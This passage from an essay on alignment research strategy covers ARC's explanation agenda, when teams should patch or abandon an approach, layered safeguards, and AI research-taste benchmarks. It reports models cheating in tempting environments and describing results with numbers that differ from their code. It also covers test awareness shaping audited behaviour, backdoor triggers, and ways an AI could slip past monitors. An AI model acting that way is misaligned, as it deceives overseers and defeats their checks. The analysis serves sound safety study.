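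He also doubts that explanations would be enough if ARC had them. An anomaly detector has to distinguish tampering from an honest response to a new situation, but both are unusual. A model that has been planning to deceive people all along behaves well in training for the same reason that it later misbehaves, so the detector may find nothing unusual. Estimates of rare events would miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The chance that a random input contains them is too small for any estimate to register, but someone might eventually supply them.

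The *Hadamard conjecture* is an awkward case even for the no-coincidence principle. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the explanation.

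Hilton replied in 2025 that the obstacles were real and the programme was daunting, but that a theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if it worked on neural networks. After further discussion, he conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of unexplained regularities.

Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, in comments under Matolcsi's critique. ARC no longer accepts any unexplained regularities in a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to work out how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is much simpler than "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The scoring rule is also unnecessary because the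 explanation should cover all the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator can use its own computing time for the unstructured details.

This is a good reply because it removes an excuse. Under the old plan, ARC could have dismissed any failure on a chess program as an unexplainable regularity, and Christiano points out that it no longer can. He also admits that the change makes the agenda more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi thanked him but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

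### Good mathematics, uncertain safety

In 2026 a mathematician considering a move into AI safety reviewed ARC's agenda. He had applied to work with ARC through a training programme and been turned down. He thought the results on random networks were solid and the open problems real, but he saw no concrete proposal for the parts of the agenda that would improve safety. He advised people who want to make a difference within a few years to work on something else. He also noted that faster estimates could help developers train more capable models.

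Winer argues that ARC has to examine a model's internals because training may have shaped it to fool people, but can learn about the model's inputs by sampling because natural data isn't designed to fool anyone. The mathematician's most original objection is that other AI models now write many of those inputs. Sampling would still describe them accurately, but they would no longer be a neutral record of what people want. He says ARC expects to filter out poisoned data, but he doubts that filters will keep up. The objection seems strongest for AI agents that mostly read each other's messages, since a deceptive model could then affect the data that developers use to judge it.

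Another reader asked Christiano how an explanation that no human can read would reveal a model's goals. He answered that developers could use it to estimate probabilities, although it would never produce a sentence like "the model isn't trying to win". If they asked for the probability that the model wins a particular chess game, the estimate would drop in games where it wasn't trying. They could also ask for the probability that investigating some incident would uncover something terrible, and the estimate should jump if the model had started to seize power.

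Christiano acknowledged that this fails if the model acts in a way that no investigation would reveal. The hard case in the ELK contest included that kind of tampering. He has ideas about how to refer to the diamond itself as the cause of what people observe, but says they are far from complete, so ARC's new direction doesn't yet handle the counterexample that led to it.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes two bets that the programme depends on. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a trained network isn't much harder than training it, which he thinks is less likely than not.

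Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This is no higher than the range Matolcsi reported from before the principle existed, though Christiano's figure includes a deadline that may be close. He also thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work as a backup for that case. He expects it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6–12 months.

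In Laudan's terms, such odds may be good enough to pursue the programme but not to accept it.

### Scoring the programme

The programme's main changes can go into a patch log like those of the two invented teams.

| Change | New claim | Result by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace penalties with explanations | Significant progress on defining explanations and detecting anomalies within six months | Neither has a precise general form | Unconfirmed |
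| Test explanations on random contexts | Mechanistic methods can match sampling on random networks | Proved for wide networks of fixed depth | Progressive |
| Correct the cumulant method for repeated neurons | Error will shrink with width at a specific rate | Measured, and it disappears without the corrections | Progressive |
| Conjecture that mechanistic methods always beat sampling | The total error can always be finite | True for several problems, false in general | Unconfirmed |
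| Accept no unexplained regularities in computation | ARC can explain small trained networks completely | Not yet achieved at 432 parameters | Unconfirmed |

The programme is arguably progressive, because its claims have become much easier to test since 2025 and some have come true, including exact rates that the theory predicted before anyone measured them. The changes also follow from one idea, that structure explains behavior, so none was brought in from outside. When the stronger conjecture failed, ARC itself published the failure.

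However, nearly all the confirmed claims are about random networks, which haven't learned anything and so can't deceive anyone. A critic could repeat Lakatos's complaint about Carnap and say that ARC began with the problem of detecting a stolen diamond and ended with the average output of random networks. The claims closest to the original problem remain unconfirmed or haven't been stated precisely.

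The first case is convincing for the mathematics. As an approach to alignment, the programme is theoretically progressive but has made almost no empirical progress, which is reasonable for a principle about a year old but poor for an effort that began in 2022. A general method that explained the 432-parameter network, and then others trained on different tasks, would greatly improve the verdict. If ARC still can't explain networks of that size by about autumn 2027, when Christiano's 6–12 months will have passed, more theorems about random networks shouldn't be enough to rescue the programme.

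## Deciding between another patch and a new approach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) may learn within about a year whether it can explain small trained networks. Most teams have no such test ahead and must decide from mixed evidence whether to repair an approach or abandon it. They can at least work out how much each failure should lower their confidence in the approach, then compare its remaining chance of success with what they could achieve elsewhere.

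### How much each failure should count

Suppose a team begins with even odds that its approach is repairable, meaning that some scheme of this kind would work, or doomed, meaning that none would. Outsiders search for counterexamples in rounds of a month each. Even a repairable approach has plenty of flaws early on, so say a round finds a fresh counterexample with probability 0.6 if the approach is repairable and 0.95 if it is doomed. Under Bayes' rule, the team multiplies its odds by the ratio of these probabilities each time a round succeeds. After five successful rounds, the odds are

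$$\frac{P(\text{doomed})}{P(\text{repairable})} = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.6}\right)^5 \approx 10$$

Now suppose that the team has instead patched what it believed was the cause of a failure, and the failure came back. It tried again, with the same result. In a repairable approach, a patch aimed at the cause should usually work, so say the failure returns with probability 0.2. In a doomed approach, the team has probably misunderstood the cause or can't remove it, and the probability is 0.9. Two returns give odds of

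$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 20$$

A failure that returns after a patch meant to remove its cause is stronger evidence against an approach than three new counterexamples. People should expect to find new flaws in almost any unfinished scheme, whether or not the approach is sound, but a returning failure is surprising if the approach is sound.

A round that finds no failure is also evidence. It has a probability of 0.4 if the approach is repairable and 0.05 if it is doomed, so the odds that the approach is doomed fall by a factor of 8, which nearly cancels the effect of the five successful rounds. A patch that holds lowers the odds by the same factor. A team that records failures but not the searches that find none will end up too pessimistic.

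All these probabilities are invented, and some of the results are sensitive to them.

| Evidence | Probability of each event if repairable | If doomed | Odds that the approach is doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fresh counterexamples | 0.6 | 0.95 | 10 to 1 |
| Five fresh counterexamples from a much stronger search | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Two returns after a patch | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20 to 1 |
| Two returns, for a team whose patches often miss | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 to 1 |

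Nobody has measured the real values, because that would take a record of approaches that eventually worked for very capable systems, and there isn't one. The exact odds therefore deserve very little trust. But the conclusion that a return is stronger evidence than a fresh counterexample seems fairly robust. Even with the clumsy team in the last row, one return multiplies the odds by 1.8, compared with about 1.6 for a counterexample in the first row.

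The multiplication also assumes that each event is independent evidence. Five counterexamples that share one cause are little stronger evidence than one, which moves the odds only from even to about 1.6 to 1. People who accept every entry in the patch log can also disagree about what to do because they started with different odds. After five independent counterexamples, someone who initially thought the approach was four times as likely to be repairable as doomed will put the odds at only 2.5 to 1 against it, while someone who thinks nine in ten alignment ideas are doomed will put them at 90 to 1.

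A more serious omission is an approach that works for today's models but fails for much more capable ones. Alignment researchers argue about this case most, and it is neither repairable nor doomed in the example's sense.

### The cost of switching

At odds of 10 to 1 against, the approach has about a 9% chance of being repairable. Whether the team should abandon it depends on the alternative. Suppose the team has a 60% chance of finishing the repairs in time if they are possible, so staying has about a 5.5% chance of success. Suppose also that a new approach has a 10% chance of being sound, but the team would have only a 40% chance of finishing in time because it would have to start again. Switching then has a 4% chance of success, so the team should stay even though its current approach is probably beyond repair.

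If the evidence had been the two returns, staying would succeed less than 3% of the time, and the team should switch.

There is often a better choice than either. After the five counterexamples, the team could make one more patch, aimed squarely at the suspected cause, and stay only if it holds. The chance that it holds is about 16%. If it does, the odds fall to nearly even and staying is worth about 27%. If it doesn't, the team switches for 4%. The combined chance of success is

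$$0.16 \times 27\% + 0.84 \times 4\% \approx 7.7\%$$

If a quick test is available, running it before deciding is better than either staying with the current approach or switching immediately. A team that agrees on the test, its date and the result that would make it abandon the approach also sets a time limit, which Feyerabend said was missing from Lakatos's account of research programmes.

Money and years already spent shouldn't affect the decision, but skills and tools should, because they affect how quickly the team can finish. Switching takes less work than it seems to if much of what the team built would be useful in another approach. For example, a team that trained monitors for one scheme can probably use them in another, while a team that spent three years on a specialized theorem might have to start from nothing.

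The best choice for a whole field may differ from the best choice for each team. If ten teams work on the same approach and it can't work, all ten fail. An eleventh team would usually add more by trying something else, even if its own chance of success were a little lower. Funders are in a better position to act on this than individual researchers, who have to consider their careers.

### When imperfect fixes add up

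Developers may not need a sound approach if they can combine several flawed ones. Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to behave well, has a second model monitor its actions, and limits what it can do without a person's permission. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, a dangerous action gets past all three with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

If a common cause defeats all three layers in 5% of cases, the probability is

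$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 5.1\%$$

which is about fifty times worse. A fourth layer that misses 10% would reduce this only to 5.01%. Halving the common cause would reduce it to 2.6%, so once a team knows that it has a common cause, almost any work on that is better than another layer.

To detect the problem, a team has to run all the layers on the same cases and count how many get past all of them, because it can't be seen in each layer's own score. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, about one should get through if the layers are independent, and about 50 if they share this weakness. Teams can easily introduce shared weaknesses by accident. Two monitors built from the same language model will probably have similar blind spots, and a person who approves actions after reading a monitor's summary will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

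Even the 0.1% figure holds only if dangerous actions arrive more or less at random. An AI that searches for a plan that gets through will succeed far more often, for the same reason that an optimizer finds the one bad option a patch has missed.

The acceptable miss rate depends on how much harm a miss can do. If the three layers together miss 0.1% of risky actions, an agent that attempts a million a day would get 1,000 past them. If these are bad edits to a program, users can undo them, and developers can study them to improve the layers. If even one of the 1,000 could be irreversible, 0.1% is far too high.

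### Learning by repair

Patching works best when developers can see failures and recover from them, and when the failures don't all come from one cause that the patches leave in place. Much of the 2026 dispute over whether current alignment methods are enough is about whether these conditions will continue to hold.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes two researchers who became much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks current strategies will be enough. He quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

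Garriga-Alonso's main argument is that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK", because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Building a model takes enormous amounts of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

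Developers can also practise repairing failures. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, studies *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign so that they can try out repairs. This is very useful because the researchers know the fault is there, but a repair that removes a planted fault might not remove one that arose by itself.

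Misbehavior is already getting harder to see in ordinary tests. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when one extra sentence at the start of the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

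Fable 5.2 had also scored close to zero on almost every environment in a larger set of cheating tests. Peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, and at first took the few flagged runs for grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had cheated in those runs and then described its solution with numbers that differed from the ones in its code. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a patch log could fill up with successes while the failure moved to situations the tests don't cover.

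Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures don't show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, and cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about that. Without that information, nobody can say how much a good audit result should count. Test awareness is also the kind of shared cause of failure that defeats layered safeguards, since it can spoil every evaluation that a model recognizes as one.

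The researchers on the other side whom Transformer interviewed mostly accept that methods have worked well so far. Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman. Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that there is no track record on it yet. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, found that basic methods for helping people supervise stronger models worked better than he had expected. But he thinks a lot "starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

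AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He estimates that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt has written that political will, international coordination and serious investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, which implies he thinks it is higher on the present course.

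The optimists have a good case about failures that developers can observe and undo. They have much less evidence about the first failure that developers can't undo, because the record so far can't include one. Transformer also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects trouble to be especially likely as AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will have many more possible actions, including ways to hide what they do. If he is right, this change could make failures harder to see and harder to reverse at the same time. Developers could then no longer learn by repairing failures, and they would have had no warning of this from a long run of successful repairs.

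Dalrymple's estimate also gives little support to Garriga-Alonso's decision to quit. A 5% chance of extinction is enormous, and a new approach that reduced it by even a tenth would justify a lot of speculative work.

### Whether researchers drift to easier problems

John Wentworth thinks the field makes these decisions badly. In his 2024 postmortem on alignment research, he argued that people drift away from the central difficulties towards problems where they can get results. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress, so he carries on.

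This can happen without anybody being careless. Suppose 100 people start work on a hard problem that matters and 100 on an easier one that doesn't. Each year, half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. After three years, about 12 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easier one. A newcomer would see six times as many people on the easier problem, publishing most of the papers, and could reasonably mistake it for the better approach.

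Defenders of experimental work reply that Wentworth is far too confident about both of his examples. The arguments against ELK and debate are worst-case counterexamples, and nobody has a theorem that rules out every scheme of either kind. The defenders would drop the research if there were such a theorem, but without one, a field that gives up at the first obstacle will never learn whether the obstacle was real. They compare this to the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every case quickly, but there are fast methods for some restricted kinds of case, and the neural networks that people actually build might also be a restricted kind. They add that researchers who treated debate as hopeless would never have run the experiments in which Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive language models led to more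 truthful answers.

They also think the theory is useful because a good researcher can play both builder and breaker on paper, then turn the breaker's story of how a scheme fails into an experiment on a real model. This may produce a mix of imperfect methods good enough to align an AI that can do alignment research, even if no single method works in the worst case.

The defenders are right that a worst-case counterexample is rarely enough to abandon an approach. But an experiment supports the approach only if the predicted failure could have appeared in it. For debate, the predicted failure is a long argument with a flaw that even the honest debater can't find. On questions where the honest debater can always find the flaw, debate should do well whether or not it is doomed on harder ones. If an experiment on these easier questions succeeds with probability 0.9 for a repairable approach and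 0.85 for a doomed one, a success multiplies the odds that the approach is repairable by only 1.06. Ten successes in a row would less than double those odds. The failure did occur in the debates about icebergs, which were a much better test because their questions were hard enough to allow it.

Before dropping an idea on theoretical grounds, a researcher should look for a cheap experiment in which the predicted failure could show up. Bob should check whether any of his ideas could have been tested this way.

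Alice's case is less clear than either side suggests. Her lack of progress is strong evidence that she won't solve ELK soon, and weaker evidence that nobody will. She may be right to leave even if the problem has a solution. But her leaving deprives the field of one of the few people who understood why the previous schemes failed, so someone less experienced will have to look for flaws in the next one.

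### When AI systems supply the counterexamples

AI systems have begun to do the breaker's job of finding counterexamples. An unreleased OpenAI model refuted ARC's stronger conjecture about mechanistic estimators, and AI auditors now invent many of the situations in which researchers test patched models. This makes counterexamples easier to find and changes how useful they are.

If an AI can break nearly any unfinished scheme within an hour, its breaking this one is almost no evidence against the approach. The stronger search in the table of invented odds illustrates this case, with five counterexamples moving even odds only to 1.5 to 1. The effort needed to break a scheme is more informative than the number of counterexamples. If a scheme took the AI ten minutes to break last year and now takes it a week, the scheme has improved, even though it still fails. This comparison requires the same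 AI with the same budget, because a newer AI might break both versions in ten minutes.

Many of the new cases will also be duplicates. An AI that returns 1,000 counterexamples to a scheme may have found one faulty assumption and described it in 1,000 settings. Most entries in the ELK contest were variations on a few ideas, even though the entrants were trying to be original. A team therefore has to sort the cases by cause before counting them, which may soon take people longer than finding them.

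Once the team has sorted the cases into families, it can estimate how many families it has missed. Ecologists do something similar when they catch and mark fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ families, with $m$ in common, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Say one AI finds 12 families and another finds 10, and 8 families are on both lists. The estimate is 15 families in total, and the two searches have found 14 of them. If only 3 families were on both lists, the estimate would be 40, with 21 not yet found.

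The formula fails if the two searches tend to find and miss the same things. Two models trained on similar text may both miss a kind of failure that nobody has written about. Their findings will then overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low. It would help if one of the searchers were a person, or at least a very different kind of program.

AI breakers are probably biased towards failures that are easy for them to check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving AI systems the safety problems that come with a numerical score, such as resistance to malicious prompts, because anyone can verify the result even if they don't trust the AI that produced it. People still have to decide which scores matter, and some questions are hard to score at all. One of frmsaul's examples is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which a team needs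 to know before it makes another patch.

Chen and colleagues had their automated researchers repair failures with existing benchmarks partly for the same reason. Researchers can use a benchmark to check whether a fix works, whereas on a problem like ELK the people judging the AI's work could miss its mistakes. This is sensible, but it could distort comparisons between approaches. An approach whose failures are easy to measure will accumulate a long list of counterexamples and patches, while one whose failures nobody can measure may have an almost empty list and look better as a result. Or the measurable approach may attract all the effort because its scores keep rising, which would be Wentworth's drift happening much faster.

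A fruitless search by an AI is also hard to interpret. People can usually check a flaw that the AI reports, but they can't easily check whether it has missed one. In the invented example, a round without a counterexample divided the odds of doom by 8, but only because a round would nearly always find one in a doomed approach. If an AI can't detect the relevant kind of failure, the probability of finding nothing might be 0.4 in a repairable approach and 0.35 in a doomed one, so finding nothing would barely change the odds. A team can partly measure an AI's ability to find flaws by planting some in a scheme and counting how many it finds. The planted flaws have to include subtle ones, and even then the test covers only flaws that somebody could think of.

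### Whether AI can judge research directions

If AI systems supply most of the counterexamples and patches, developers may also want them to decide when to change approach. There is some evidence about how good their judgment is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner, and spent about ten minutes on it altogether. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with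 that researcher's preference about 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% they would get by guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but no other model improved consistently with longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so general ability doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment. With so few pairs, each score has an error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to rank the models reliably.

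Part of the gap arises because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered their questions, even though the models saw the same instructions as the researchers not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so this mistake looks fixable. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

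Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the human figure of 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected for a clear preference. The models had no partner to discuss the proposals with. In the recorded discussions, the most common source of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Different views about a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty accounted for 21%, and misreading the proposal for 17%. The choice between a patch and a new approach depends heavily on how well techniques generalize, so experienced people are likely to disagree about it too. Agreement with researchers also doesn't show that a proposal was good, because nobody carried out the research.

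Models do much better once somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts at about a thirtieth of the cost and with less than half the experimental computation. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency. An AI like this could already run the quick test that a team needs before deciding whether to switch approaches.

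Choosing the problem seems to be a different skill. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, and compared them with research published in 2026. The models often picked the same broad directions as researchers but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both this benchmark and TASTE reward a model for agreeing with researchers. If Wentworth is right about how researchers choose, a model with a perfect score would have learned to drift towards tractable problems as they do.
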